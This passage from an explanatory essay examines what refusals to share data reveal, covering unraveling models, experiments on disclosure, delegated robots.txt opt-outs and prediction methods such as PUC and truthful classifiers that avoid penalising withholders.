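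The measure of withholding also has limits. Cullen and Nicholas checked 100 missing entries against the original forms and found no amount on 95% of them, which confirms that the answers were missing but does not show why. Some people with irregular work may not have known their annual wages, and one member of a household often answered for the others. Among people who answered for themselves, a one-standard-deviation increase in a county's inequality was associated with only 5.8% more withholding, compared with 21% in the basic analysis of all wage earners.

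If both the richest and the poorest people tend to withhold information about their wealth, a refusal is evidence that someone is at one of the extremes, but not of which one. For example, if people in the top and bottom tenths are twice as likely to withhold as everyone else, a refusal raises the probability that a person is in one of these two groups from 20% to 33%, but leaves the two groups equally likely. An assistant that took the refusal as a sign of wealth would usually be wrong.

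### How the request changes who shares

People also respond to how a company asks. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users for the lowest price at which they would share data such as their posts, likes and lists of friends with researchers and advertisers. Participants knew the researchers might buy the data at a randomly drawn price, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

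The researchers randomised the form's default answer and its price list. They preselected "yes" for some people (an opt-out default), "no" for others (an opt-in default) and neither for the rest. The prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. In the published version of the study, the opt-out default lowered people's valuations of their data by 22% compared with the opt-in default, and the low price list lowered them by 37% compared with the high one.

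The low price list also raised the proportion of answers in which people refused to share at any price, from 15.5% with the high list to 21.2%. Some of these people may have taken offence at the low offers. Lin and Strulov-Shlain also suggest that others refused at any price as a shortcut because their valuation was far above the listed prices.

Younger, poorer and less educated participants placed lower values on their data and were more easily influenced by the form. A form designed to collect as much data as possible can therefore attract even more of the people who were already likely to share. This makes the data less representative if a company stops at a fixed number of participants, but if it keeps paying the same price to everyone who accepts, the form may bring in enough people to make the data more representative. At a given price, switching from the form that collected the most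 data to the one that collected the most representative data reduced bias by 46.5% on average and the amount of data by only 7.7%.

A developer cannot reuse one form's likelihood ratio for another, because different forms lead different people to withhold. A default setting can also weaken the inference. Suppose the evening record were off until the user turned it on, half of all users never opened the settings, whatever they preferred, and the other half decided as in the first column of the earlier table. The record would then be off for 68.5% of the people who want quiet and 55% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.25. Because most of the missing records would belong to people who had made no decision, an assistant that finds the record off should raise its estimate from 60% to only about 65%, instead of 85%.

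### Refusals that someone else made

Records sometimes show a refusal that the user never made. European Union law lets AI developers copy lawfully accessible web pages for text and data mining unless the rightholder opts out in a machine-readable form. Sites usually do this in robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages they may visit. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined about 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 to find out who had written their opt-outs.

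Many of the opt-outs were default settings from the companies that provide the sites' software or hosting. These defaults accounted for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list and 15% to 20% on the other three. When a company's opt-out was on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves.

Shoptet, a platform for online shops, was responsible for most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs. Lawenda looked at archived copies of 25 of its shops and found that the opt-out appeared on 23 between August and September 2026. An observer who read each file as its owner's decision would conclude that thousands of shopkeepers had turned against AI training within a few weeks.

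Lawenda calls this delegated consent, because a company sets the signal on behalf of its users. The owners may still agree with it. An owner who knows about the default and leaves it in place has arguably made a choice, but the file looks the same if the owner has never heard of it. Lawenda did not survey owners, and whether a default legally counts as the rightholder's decision is unsettled. Treating a missing opt-out as consent can also be a mistake, because the owner may object but use a platform that doesn't offer one.

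The lists of sites came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that AI developers often use for training, which does not collect pages from sites that block it. Lawenda therefore also drew a random sample from the complete register of Slovak domains. In that sample, 4.3% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. Company defaults accounted for only 30% of the opt-outs in the random sample, compared with 71% on the list. The sites most determined to refuse were the least likely to be counted. A developer who studies withholding among active users could similarly miss people who objected so strongly that they deleted their accounts.

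Lawenda identified company defaults by comparing each file with known templates and looking for identical copies. If an assistant's developer has no log of who changed a setting, a change across thousands of accounts on the same day suggests that an administrator or a software update made it. In either case, the likelihood ratio for the individual user is close to 1.

### When people care what their choices reveal

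People who know that someone is watching may also change what they do, but the calculations so far treat a shared signal as honest evidence of what the user prefers. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) studies what an observer can learn when people change their behavior in this way.

Their example is Alice, who chooses among three political blogs, a, b and c. She likes a best but does not want her politics known, and an observer who sees her choose a will conclude that she prefers it to the others. She may therefore choose b. In the model, Alice cares about both the blog she reads and the set of comparisons her choice reveals. Choosing b reveals "b over a" and "b over c".

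Cummings and colleagues prove that any set of choices, one from each menu, is compatible with any ranking of the blogs, even if her preferences satisfy two assumptions. Monotonicity means that, for the same blog, she always prefers to reveal fewer comparisons. Separability means that if she prefers a to b when both would reveal the same thing, she prefers a whatever that thing is.

This is because different choices from the same menu reveal different comparisons. Choosing a reveals "a over b" and "a over c", while choosing b reveals "b over a" and "b over c". Neither set contains the other, so monotonicity does not determine which one Alice would rather reveal. Separability applies only when two choices reveal the same comparisons, which never happens here. Her dislike of one revelation can therefore always explain why she passed over her favourite blog. The result still holds if Alice expects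 the observer to know about her privacy concerns and she worries that avoiding a will look suspicious.

To make the theory testable, Cummings and colleagues add a specific formula. Alice's benefit from choosing x is:

u(x) − the sum of v(x, y) over every other option y on the menu

Here u(x) is the value of x itself, and v(x, y) is the value she loses by revealing that she prefers x to y. Some patterns of choice contradict this formula. In the following example with four options, each row compares a menu of two options with the same menu after y is added.

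| Menu | Choice | Menu with y | Choice | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z | z | x, y, z | x | v(z, y) > v(x, y) |
| w, z | w | w, y, z | z | v(w, y) > v(z, y) |
| x, w | x | x, y, w | w | v(x, y) > v(w, y) |

In the first row, adding y to the menu adds a penalty of v(z, y) to choosing z and v(x, y) to choosing x. Alice switches from z to x, so v(z, y) must be larger. Together, the three rows require v(z, y) > v(x, y) > v(w, y) > v(z, y), which is impossible, so someone who made these six choices could not be following the formula.

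A formula can be testable and still fail to reveal what a person wants. If the menu has only two options, such as a quiet evening and a night out, a person who prefers one may choose the other because of a strong enough aversion to revealing that preference. To infer the preference, a developer would need to see each user choose from several overlapping menus, and would have to assume that these aversions add up.

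The result concerns which preferences are possible, not how likely each one is, so a developer with outside evidence about how often people disguise their preferences can still estimate probabilities, as in the calculation at the start of this section. The result also depends on Alice knowing that someone is watching. In Lin's experiment, people answered before they knew that a company would ask for their answers, so they had less reason to disguise them. An assistant's users, however, can see in their settings that the evening record is on, and some who leave it on may respond to reminders with the record in mind. Even the 60% figure for sharers therefore assumes that they behave as they would without the record.

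## How people respond when silence is held against them

Users who know that a company draws conclusions from a refusal may reconsider refusing. In Lin's model, the firm gives the same discount to everyone who withholds their data, and the right discount depends on who withholds. Economists worked out the possible consequences around 1980, in a theory about sellers who can prove the quality of their products. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces the theory to papers by Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and others.

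### Unraveling

The argument also applies to users. Suppose a company sorts 1,000 users into five quality levels, with 200 users at each. It gives a discount of $1 at level 1, $2 at level 2 and so on up to $5. The level depends on a record that users can share or withhold but cannot falsify. The company does not know the levels of users who withhold, so it gives each of them the average discount for everyone who withholds.

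If everyone withholds, the discount is $3. Users at levels 4 and 5 would get more by sharing, so they share. The remaining withholders are at levels 1 to 3, so the company lowers their discount to $2. This gives users at level 3 a reason to share, and the process continues.

| Levels that withhold | Discount for withholders | Who gains by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $3.00 | Levels 4 and 5 |
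| 1 to 3 | $2.00 | Level 3 |
| 1 and 2 | $1.50 | Level 2 |
| 1 | $1.00 | Nobody |

This process is called unraveling. At the end, only users at level 1 withhold, and they get $1 whether they share or not. The company knows everyone's level without having required anyone to share. Users at level 2 get $1 less than when everybody withheld, but any who went back to withholding would get only $1.

The argument assumes that sharing a record is no burden, that the company knows every user has one, that the company draws the correct conclusion from silence, and that every user wants to appear to be at the highest level, whatever their true level.

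### Costs and missing records

Suppose sharing costs each user the equivalent of $0.75 in effort or lost privacy. Users at levels 3 to 5 still share, and the discount for withholders falls to $1.50 as before. A user at level 2 would net only $1.25 by sharing, so users at levels 1 and 2 withhold and the process stops.

A different outcome is also possible at the same cost. If the company believes that only users at level 1 withhold, it offers withholders $1. Users at level 2 then share, because sharing gets them $1.25, so the company's belief is correct. Both outcomes are equilibria because in each one the company is right about who withholds and no user would gain by switching.

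Doubt about whether a user has anything to share can also stop unraveling. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 users, spread evenly across the levels, never used the feature and have no record. The company cannot distinguish them from users who withhold. If the 320 users with records at levels 1 and 2 withhold, the group without a visible record has 520 people and an average level of about 2.08, so a user at level 2 does slightly better by withholding. People who withhold on purpose therefore benefit when other users' records are missing by default or by accident.

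Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine these cases in one model. A sender has information worth x and would pay a cost c to disclose it. The receiver cannot see either number if the sender stays silent. Let S be the value that the receiver assigns to a silent sender. The sender discloses if:

x − c ≥ S

The receiver's belief is correct if S is the average value among the people who stay silent:

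S = E(x | x − c < S)

If c is zero for everyone, the result is unraveling. A fixed positive c gives the $0.75 example. If c is zero for some people and infinite for others, the model describes users who may have no record. Lin measured intrinsic preferences for privacy, which fit the general version because they vary between people and a company cannot see them.

When several equilibria are possible, Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the one with the highest S, which has the least disclosure. In the $0.75 example, users at levels 1 and 2 would both gain by persuading the company that silence means "level 1 or 2", and that message would be true if exactly those users sent it.

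Unraveling can occur even when disclosure has a positive cost, if extremely bad values are common enough. In one of the paper's examples, the people below any given negative value are on average exactly one unit worse than that value. The person with the best value in a silent group is therefore judged one unit too low and will disclose if doing so costs less than one unit, so no group of senders can remain silent.

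Bertomeu and colleagues also applied the model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies whose managers could choose whether to publish an earnings forecast. Managers often published bad forecasts, which a model with one fixed cost cannot explain. The estimated costs varied about six times as much as the managers' expectations of earnings. Silence therefore lowered expected earnings by only 0.11 standard deviations.

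This estimate relies on actual earnings, which companies eventually publish even if their managers made no forecast. An assistant rarely has comparable information. The estimate also assumes that the cost of disclosure is unrelated to the news. Without that assumption, Bertomeu and colleagues could narrow the answer only to a range. Self-censoring causes the same difficulty for an assistant.

### Receivers who trust silence too much

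Jin and colleagues tested whether people are as suspicious of silence as unraveling requires. In their main experiment, 324 people played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the true number or say nothing, and the other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

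Some players kept the same role throughout, while others switched at random. In one group of 90 people, players learned the secret number after every round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Average secret number after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
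| Average secret number after silence, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Senders behaved partly as the theory predicts. They reported only 11% of the 1s but more than 90% of the 4s and 5s. They also withheld more than half of the 2s, although the theory predicts that they would report them. Without feedback, withholding a 2 was sensible because receivers guessed above 2 on average after silence.

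Receivers went wrong by underestimating how often senders reported middling numbers. After the 45 rounds, receivers without feedback estimated on average that about 27% of senders whose secret number was 2 had reported it, when the true figure was about 42%. Receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten in an extra task. Showing players how often everyone in their session had reported each number did not significantly change later guesses. Receivers learned to be suspicious only when they saw the secret number round after round.

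An assistant does not normally get this feedback, because a withheld preference stays hidden even after the assistant acts. The assistant can easily remain as trusting as the receivers in the table.

Senders' limited reasoning can stop unraveling too. In a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, workers decided whether to reveal their productivity to an employer. Revealing was profitable for less productive workers only if more productive workers also revealed. Workers were less likely to reveal when working this out took more steps of reasoning. Jin and colleagues point out that a computer played the employer, so receivers' trust cannot explain the result.

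### People who dislike the refusal itself

Other experiments suggest that people judge silence too harshly. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments. Leslie John described one to the Harvard Gazette (2016), in which participants chose between dating a "Revealer", who had admitted to very unappealing behaviour such as frequently forgetting to tell partners about a sexually transmitted disease, and a "Hider", who had withheld information. In another experiment, described by Discover, people acting as employers preferred a job candidate who admitted using drugs to one who left the question unanswered.

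John and colleagues found that people lost trust in someone who had chosen to hide something, and so judged that person negatively. Those who hid information did not expect this reaction. In Jin and colleagues' game, by contrast, senders predicted receivers' guesses fairly accurately.

A failed replication weakens the evidence from John and colleagues' seven experiments. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments with samples that were on average 3.5 times as large as the originals. Fourteen produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The one from John and colleagues' paper did not, according to FORRT's *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result from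 each paper, so the failure does not refute the other six experiments, but it does make the size of the effect uncertain.

Even if the effect is real, it does not contradict Jin and colleagues. In the unraveling model, silence is never worse than the worst possible disclosure. A user who withholds gets at least $1, the same amount as a user who admits to level 1. An employer who prefers someone who admits to the worst answer over someone who does not answer must therefore object to the refusal itself, in addition to any guess about what it hides.

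Jin and colleagues' game gave receivers little reason to object to a sender's silence. A computer assigned the sender's number at random, the sender was anonymous, and receivers earned money only for guessing accurately. John and colleagues asked people to choose someone to date or hire, where trust matters in itself. A person can therefore underestimate how bad a hidden fact is and still dislike someone for hiding it.

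Both reactions appear in comments from a study of political partisanship, *Unequal treatment toward copartisans versus non-copartisans*. Its participants decided how much money to give a partner, and some partners hid their party after learning the participant's. One Democrat felt slighted and gave little. Another guessed that the partner was a Republican who expected to be punished. The comments do not show how common each reaction is.

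A company could build either reaction to silence into software. A scoring system might estimate the missing answer from other people's answers, or it might deduct points for every unanswered question. The deduction can leave a person who refuses to answer with a lower score than any honest answer would, and collecting better data about what people hide would not correct this.

### When the assistant shares the user's goals

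In the experiments with secret numbers, senders wanted a high guess whatever their number was, but a user usually wants an assistant to guess correctly. Someone who prefers quiet evenings and someone who wants reminders both benefit when the assistant learns their preference. If the assistant used the record only to serve each user and sharing a preference had no downside, nobody would have a reason to hide theirs.

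A user who still withholds information must have some other reason. The record might leak, other people in the household might see it, or the company might later use it to set prices. The user may also doubt that the assistant shares their goals, especially if its developer earns money from advertisers.

Doctors and patients are a useful comparison because both generally want the patient to be healthy. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* asked people in two online samples why they had withheld relevant information from a clinician.

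| Reason | One sample | The other sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to be judged or lectured | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Did not want to hear how harmful the behaviour was | 75.7% | 61.1% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% |
| Did not want to seem a difficult patient | 50.8% | 38.1% |
| Did not want to take up the clinician's time | 45.2% | 35.9% |

Most of these reasons concern how the clinician might react. An assistant could give users similar reasons to withhold information by commenting on what it learns, even if it never shared the information with anyone.

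People's reasons for withholding information can also make a refusal informative, so the data may not be missing at random even when shared goals remove the pressure that drives unraveling. People with unhealthy habits have more reason to expect a lecture, so a patient's silence about a habit may be evidence of it even though doctor and patient want the same thing. Fear of a leak, by contrast, may be equally common among people who want quiet evenings and people who don't, in which case silence caused by that fear would not indicate which they prefer.

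### Users who manage what a system learns

Users can also influence an assistant without turning anything off. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024) uses a model that Cen and co-authors proposed in 2023. At each step, a platform recommends an item Z and the user responds with a behaviour B, such as clicking "like" or watching for a certain time. The user gets a benefit U(Z, B) and believes the platform chooses the next item based on everything that has happened so far.

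A naive user chooses the behaviour with the greatest immediate benefit. A strategic user chooses behaviour that maximises the expected total benefit over T steps:

E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

Suppose a user values a cat video at 1. If they click it, they expect the next nine videos to be about cats too, and they value each of those at only 0.2. If they skip it, they expect nine varied videos worth 0.5 each. Clicking gives a total of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, while skipping gives 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. A strategic user therefore skips a video they would have liked, and a platform that assumes users are naive infers that this user dislikes cat videos.

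The user in Cen and colleagues' model avoids the video because an accurate signal would lead to worse recommendations, which can happen even when the platform is trying to please them. They do not mind the platform knowing their preferences. By contrast, Alice in Cummings and colleagues' example avoids her favourite blog because she does not want anyone to know her politics.

To measure such behaviour, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end. They told the other half that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences, but did not promise recommendations.

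Everyone first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, the researchers gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned preferences, while controlling which songs it recommended. Participants who read that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who did not. Cen and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were trying to improve their recommendations and not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

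In the experiment, people adapted to what they believed about the algorithm by pressing a button more often, which is not withholding. The evidence of withholding comes from a survey after the experiment, in which nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on the platforms they use. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid seeing too much of it, and others said they used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. These self-reports show that the behaviour exists, but they don't measure how much data it distorts.

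### How a rule changes the data behind it

A developer who changes how an assistant treats people who withhold information may therefore also change who withholds it. In the earlier medication-reminder example, disturbing a person who wants quiet carries a penalty of 1, and failing to remind someone who would welcome it carries a penalty of 2. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users want quiet, and the assistant always makes the right choice for people who share information.

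Each user is also somewhat reluctant to share, perhaps from fear of leaks. This reluctance is spread evenly from 0 to 4 across users and is unrelated to their preferences. Users share if their reluctance is smaller than the loss they would suffer by withholding.

If the assistant sends no reminders to withholders, the 600 people who want quiet can withhold without losing anything. The 400 who welcome reminders would each lose 2 by withholding, so half of them share and the other 200 withhold. If the assistant sends reminders to all withholders, those 400 have no reason to share. The people who want quiet would each lose 1 by withholding, so a quarter of them share and the other 450 withhold.

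| | No reminders for withholders | Reminders for withholders |
|---|---|---|
| Withholders who want quiet | 600 | 450 |
| Withholders who would welcome reminders | 200 | 400 |
| Proportion of withholders who want quiet | 75% | 53% |
| Better action for those withholders | No reminders | Reminders |
| Total loss, including the cost of sharing | 600 | 525 |

Sending no reminders is better only when more than two thirds of the users who withhold information want none. Once users have adjusted to a rule, those who still withhold are disproportionately those it suits, so each rule looks correct. A developer who started with no reminders could learn the exact proportion from private reports and still keep a rule that leaves users worse off overall.

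When interests conflict, a rule can instead undermine itself. Suppose that every month the company in the discount example audits the users who withhold information and adjusts their discount to match what it finds. The discount falls from $3 to $2, then to $1.50 and $1. Each figure is accurate for the users who were withholding when the company calculated it, but becomes wrong once users respond to it.

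People who refuse to share on principle lose money because other people with lower levels withhold for financial reasons. If 200 users, spread evenly across the levels, won't share at any price, the arithmetic is the same as for users who have no record. The discount settles at about $2.08, whereas those 200 users would receive $3 on average if the company knew their levels.

Even a very large sample of past refusals cannot show how people will respond to a new rule. To find out, a developer could announce different rules to randomly chosen groups and compare the results after people have had time to react.

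### Committing to a rule in advance

A developer can also publish a rule for how it treats users who withhold and promise not to change it based on who withholds. Suppose the company promises every withholder a $3 discount. Users at levels 4 and 5 share to get more, users at levels 1 and 2 withhold, and users at level 3 get the same either way. Unraveling stops because the company no longer recalculates the discount.

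The promise costs the company $600 more than full unraveling would, because it pays an extra $2 to each of the 200 users at level 1 and an extra $1 to each of the 200 at level 2. Once users have made their choices, the company could save money by breaking the promise. Users who expect this have little reason to rely on it, unless a contract, an outside audit or a legal penalty deters the company from breaking it.

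An assistant that shares its users' goals has less reason to break such a promise, but commitment can still help it. Suppose the developer wants to move from the first column of the table to the second. Before users adjust, the assistant sends unwanted reminders to 600 people, and the total loss rises from 600 to 800. The loss falls to 525 only after some of those people start sharing and some people who welcome reminders stop sharing. A developer who judged the rule by its first results would abandon it, and users who expected that would have no reason to adjust.

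Cen and colleagues' experiment offers some support for stating rules openly, because short descriptions were enough to change what people did. In their model, however, users respond to what they believe about the algorithm. A promise will therefore change their behaviour only if they read and trust it, and a false promise they trust will change it too. Outside checks are therefore important even if a published rule appears to be working.

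Publishing a rule also shows people how to exploit it. This is a serious objection when a company sets discounts, because users can work out exactly when withholding information will get them one. The objection is weaker when an assistant uses the rule only to learn what its users like. If users press "like" more often because they know it counts, they may be communicating their preferences more clearly.

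Whether a commitment protects people who withhold depends on the rule the company commits to. The company could protect them, for example, by promising to treat them no worse than if they had never had a record to share. If it instead promised them no discount at all, even users at level 1 would share to get their $1, and only people with a strong enough objection to sharing would refuse.

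## Building systems that do not use a refusal against the user

A company that promises not to penalise withholders may break that promise unintentionally, because an ordinary model can learn from past data how withholders differ from sharers. Some prediction systems for optional data are designed to learn nothing from a refusal. Others are designed so that nobody gets a better result by hiding something, and these systems can treat withholders harshly.

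### Predicting only from what the user provided

*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) describes a health insurer that sets premiums using base features, such as state and type of plan, that every customer must provide. Customers can also choose to use a fitness app that gives the insurer a score. The paper's invented data include three customers in New South Wales with the same basic plan.

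| Fitness score | Treatment costs |
|---|---|
| 87% | $3,000 |
| 92% | $5,000 |
| Withheld | $64,000 |

An ordinary model predicts costs of $64,000 for a new customer with this plan and no score, because the only past customer who matches that description cost $64,000. A model that never uses fitness scores predicts $24,000, the average of all three. The $40,000 difference comes entirely from the refusal.

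Leemann and colleagues' rule against this is the Availability Inference Restriction, which has two parts. First, a prediction for a withholder may depend only on the base features B, through some function g(B). Second, g may not predict withholders' outcomes more accurately than f*, the best model that uses only base features and learns from everyone:

E[loss of g(B) | R = 0] ≥ E[loss of f*(B) | R = 0]

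As before, R is 0 for withholders and 1 for sharers. The second part is necessary because a developer could otherwise fit g to withholders alone. In this example, g would then predict $64,000, even though its only inputs were the customer's state and plan.

The researchers prove that no rule satisfying the restriction has a lower expected loss than Protected User Consent (PUC). With squared error as the loss, PUC predicts:

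- E(Y | B) for a withholder
- E(Y | B, Z, R = 1) for a sharer

Here Y is the outcome, such as treatment costs, and Z is the optional signal. The proof considers users who withhold Z separately from those who share it. The restriction sets a minimum loss for withholders, which f* achieves, and does not limit accuracy for sharers. PUC therefore does at least as well on average as a model that ignores Z.

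The restriction alone protects customers less than PUC does, because it limits only accuracy. A prediction of $104,000 would be as far from the true $64,000 as $24,000 is, so it would satisfy the restriction but leave the customer much worse off. PUC prevents this by fixing the prediction at $24,000.

PUC removes only what the refusal itself would add to the prediction, so the insurer can still infer the withheld information from other data. If most people in one state were unfit, for example, someone there who withheld their fitness data could still get a high prediction.

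### Training a model to ignore the gap

Deleting the missingness indicator does not achieve this, because the blank field carries the same information. Leemann and colleagues instead change the training data, using a method called PUC-inducing data augmentation (PUCIDA):

1. For each sharer, the developer adds a copy with the same base features and outcome but without the optional signal.
2. The developer leaves the withholders' entries unchanged.
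3. The developer trains any ordinary model on the enlarged dataset.

In the insurance example, the three entries without a score now have costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000, so the model predicts their average, $24,000, for anyone who withholds a score. The original entries with scores remain in the data, and people who share their scores still get predictions based on them.

With several optional signals, the number of copies would double for each signal a person shared. The developer can avoid this by sampling each person with a weight of 2ᵏ, where k is the number of signals they shared, and erasing each shared signal in a sampled entry with probability 1/2. If a customer shares a fitness score but withholds medical test results, the model then compares them with everyone who shared a fitness score, whether or not they shared test results.

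The researchers prove that the best possible model for the altered data satisfies PUC. For a simple estimator, the bound on the average squared deviation from PUC is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, but it doubles with each additional optional signal.

### Results on eight datasets

Leemann and colleagues tested the method on eight real datasets. Five involved yes-or-no predictions, and the table shows how often people who withheld information received the favourable prediction.

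| Dataset | Base features only | Ordinary model | PUCIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
| Reoffending | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| Income above $50,000 | 13.9% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| Water treatment plant | 87.1% | 84.5% | 87.4% |
| Colic in horses | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7.0% |

The ordinary model reduced withholders' chances by up to 18 percentage points. In the other three datasets, where the models predicted a number, its predictions for withholders were 5% to 19% lower than those of the model with base features only, while PUCIDA's were 0.1% to 3.8% higher. Filling in missing values with the average or median instead of zero hardly changed the ordinary model's results.

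PUCIDA was somewhat less accurate than the ordinary model. In the three yes-or-no datasets about people, its error rate was 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points higher, though still lower than that of the model with base features only. Most of the additional errors were about withholders. In the reoffending data, PUCIDA's error rate among withholders was 44.5%, compared with 41.5% for the ordinary model. Among sharers, the two models' error rates were almost the same.

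None of these tests included anyone who had actually refused to share. For six of the datasets, the researchers removed values themselves and made unfavourable values more likely to be missing. The other two datasets had real gaps, but they contained data about horses and a water treatment plant.

The guarantee also requires a model flexible enough to fit the altered data. With decision trees limited to four levels, for example, PUCIDA gave people who withheld information in the reoffending data the favourable prediction 14 percentage points more often than the base model did.

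### Users who share only good news

Customers may care more about a low premium than about privacy or accuracy. Suppose they can see both possible premiums and share their score only if doing so would not raise the premium. Leemann and colleagues prove that PUC then has the lowest expected loss of any rule, provided the insurer charges withholders the base premium ($24,000 in the example).

Customers share their score if it justifies a premium below $24,000, and the insurer charges them that lower premium. If the score justifies a higher premium, they withhold it and pay $24,000. The insurer cannot improve its prediction by offering a discount to a customer who withholds their score, because that would move the premium even further from the expected cost.

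The result depends heavily on the condition that the insurer cannot change the base premium. Otherwise, it would find that withholders cost more than $24,000 on average and charge them more, which could start unraveling. Leemann and colleagues justify the condition by noting that many countries prohibit insurers from raising the base premium for people who do not share data but allow bonuses for those who do.

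PUCIDA also lost more accuracy in the tests with strategic users, where its error rates were 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's.

Premiums can fall short of the insurer's costs even when the prediction error is low. The three customers in the table cost $72,000 in total, but the PUC predictions for them add up to $3,000 + $5,000 + $24,000 = $32,000. An insurer that charged these amounts would have to recover the other $40,000, perhaps by raising everyone's premium.

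### Giving nobody a reason to hide

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) examines the problem from the decision-maker's side. Many applicants to US colleges take both main admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the score that helps them. Others take only one test, and the college cannot tell the two groups apart. If everyone had both scores, the college could reject any application missing one.

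They call a classifier f truthful if hiding information never helps. Let f equal 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. For every full application x, and every version x′ that leaves something out:

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

In their example, each score is either high or low. Judging only by how likely applicants are to be qualified, the college would accept those with a high SAT score and those who took only the ACT and did well. It would reject applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score, but they could get in by hiding their SAT score. The best truthful classifier therefore also rejects applicants who report only a high ACT score, even though some of them are hiding nothing.

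To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that 40 applicants have a low SAT score and a high ACT score, and 10 of them are qualified. Another 25 have only a high ACT score, and 20 of them are qualified. Rejecting the first group and accepting the second would produce 10 + 5 = 15 mistakes, but that rule would not be truthful. Accepting both groups produces 35 mistakes and rejecting both produces 30, so the college rejects both.

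The researchers propose three ways to build a truthful classifier:

- MINCUT finds the truthful classifier with the fewest mistakes when the distribution of applicants is known. It represents each possible application as a point in a network. Accepting an application carries a penalty for the unqualified people who submit it, and rejecting it carries one for the qualified people. An infinite penalty prevents the classifier from rejecting x while accepting x′. A standard algorithm then divides the network into acceptances and rejections at the lowest total penalty.
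- Hill-climbing trains several classifiers, each of which requires certain features and rejects anyone who lacks one. An applicant gets in if any of them says yes, so leaving something out can only reduce the number of chances. The method repeatedly retrains each classifier on the applicants whom all the others reject, until accuracy stops improving. The researchers prove that every truthful classifier can take this form of several classifiers with different required features.
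- Incentive-compatible logistic regression (IC-LR) gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Feature values cannot be negative, a missing feature counts as zero, and the method resets any negative weight to zero during training. Leaving out a feature can therefore never raise the total. For a feature that counts against the applicant, such as debt, the developer can use an inverted version.

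Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit applications from four countries. They balanced the datasets so that guessing would be right half the time, then removed 20% of the values at random to represent honest gaps. The table compares IC-LR with ordinary logistic regression that fills gaps with the average or most common value. Both methods used all available features, with numerical values divided into ranges.

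| Correct decisions | Ordinary, if nobody hides anything | Ordinary, if applicants hide strategically | IC-LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Strategic applicants made the ordinary model almost useless in Poland and Taiwan. IC-LR scored at most three percentage points lower than the ordinary model under full honesty. MINCUT got only 50% to 55% right with so many features, because the training data had too few examples of most feature combinations. Hill-climbing was the most consistent of the three methods with only four features.

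The strategic results assume that applicants know the classifier and choose the best response to it. The methods also need truthful training data, which a company may not have if people were already hiding information when it collected the data.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if a system accepted empty applications, anyone could get in by submitting one.

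### Whether one system can achieve both aims

PUC still leaves some users a reason to withhold information. In the insurance example, someone who withholds their fitness score pays $24,000, the average for people with the same base features. If fitness scores affect the predictions at all, some people would pay more than that average if they shared their scores, so they can save money by withholding them.

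Leemann and colleagues consider the alternative, in which sharing less can only lead to a less favorable prediction. The insurer would have to treat anyone who withholds their score as if it were the worst possible. They reject this option because it effectively forces people to share, and argue that an insurer that wants to do that should openly make the score mandatory.

A bonus system can avoid the conflict by giving up some accuracy for sharers. Withholders pay the base premium of $24,000, and sharers pay the lower of that amount and the premium their score justifies. The insurer draws no conclusion from a refusal, and nobody saves money by refusing. Leemann and colleagues prove that this system has the lowest expected loss among rules under which sharing can never raise a premium above the base. It still has the earlier funding problem because it charges high-cost customers less than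 they are expected to cost.

### Showing people what they would gain

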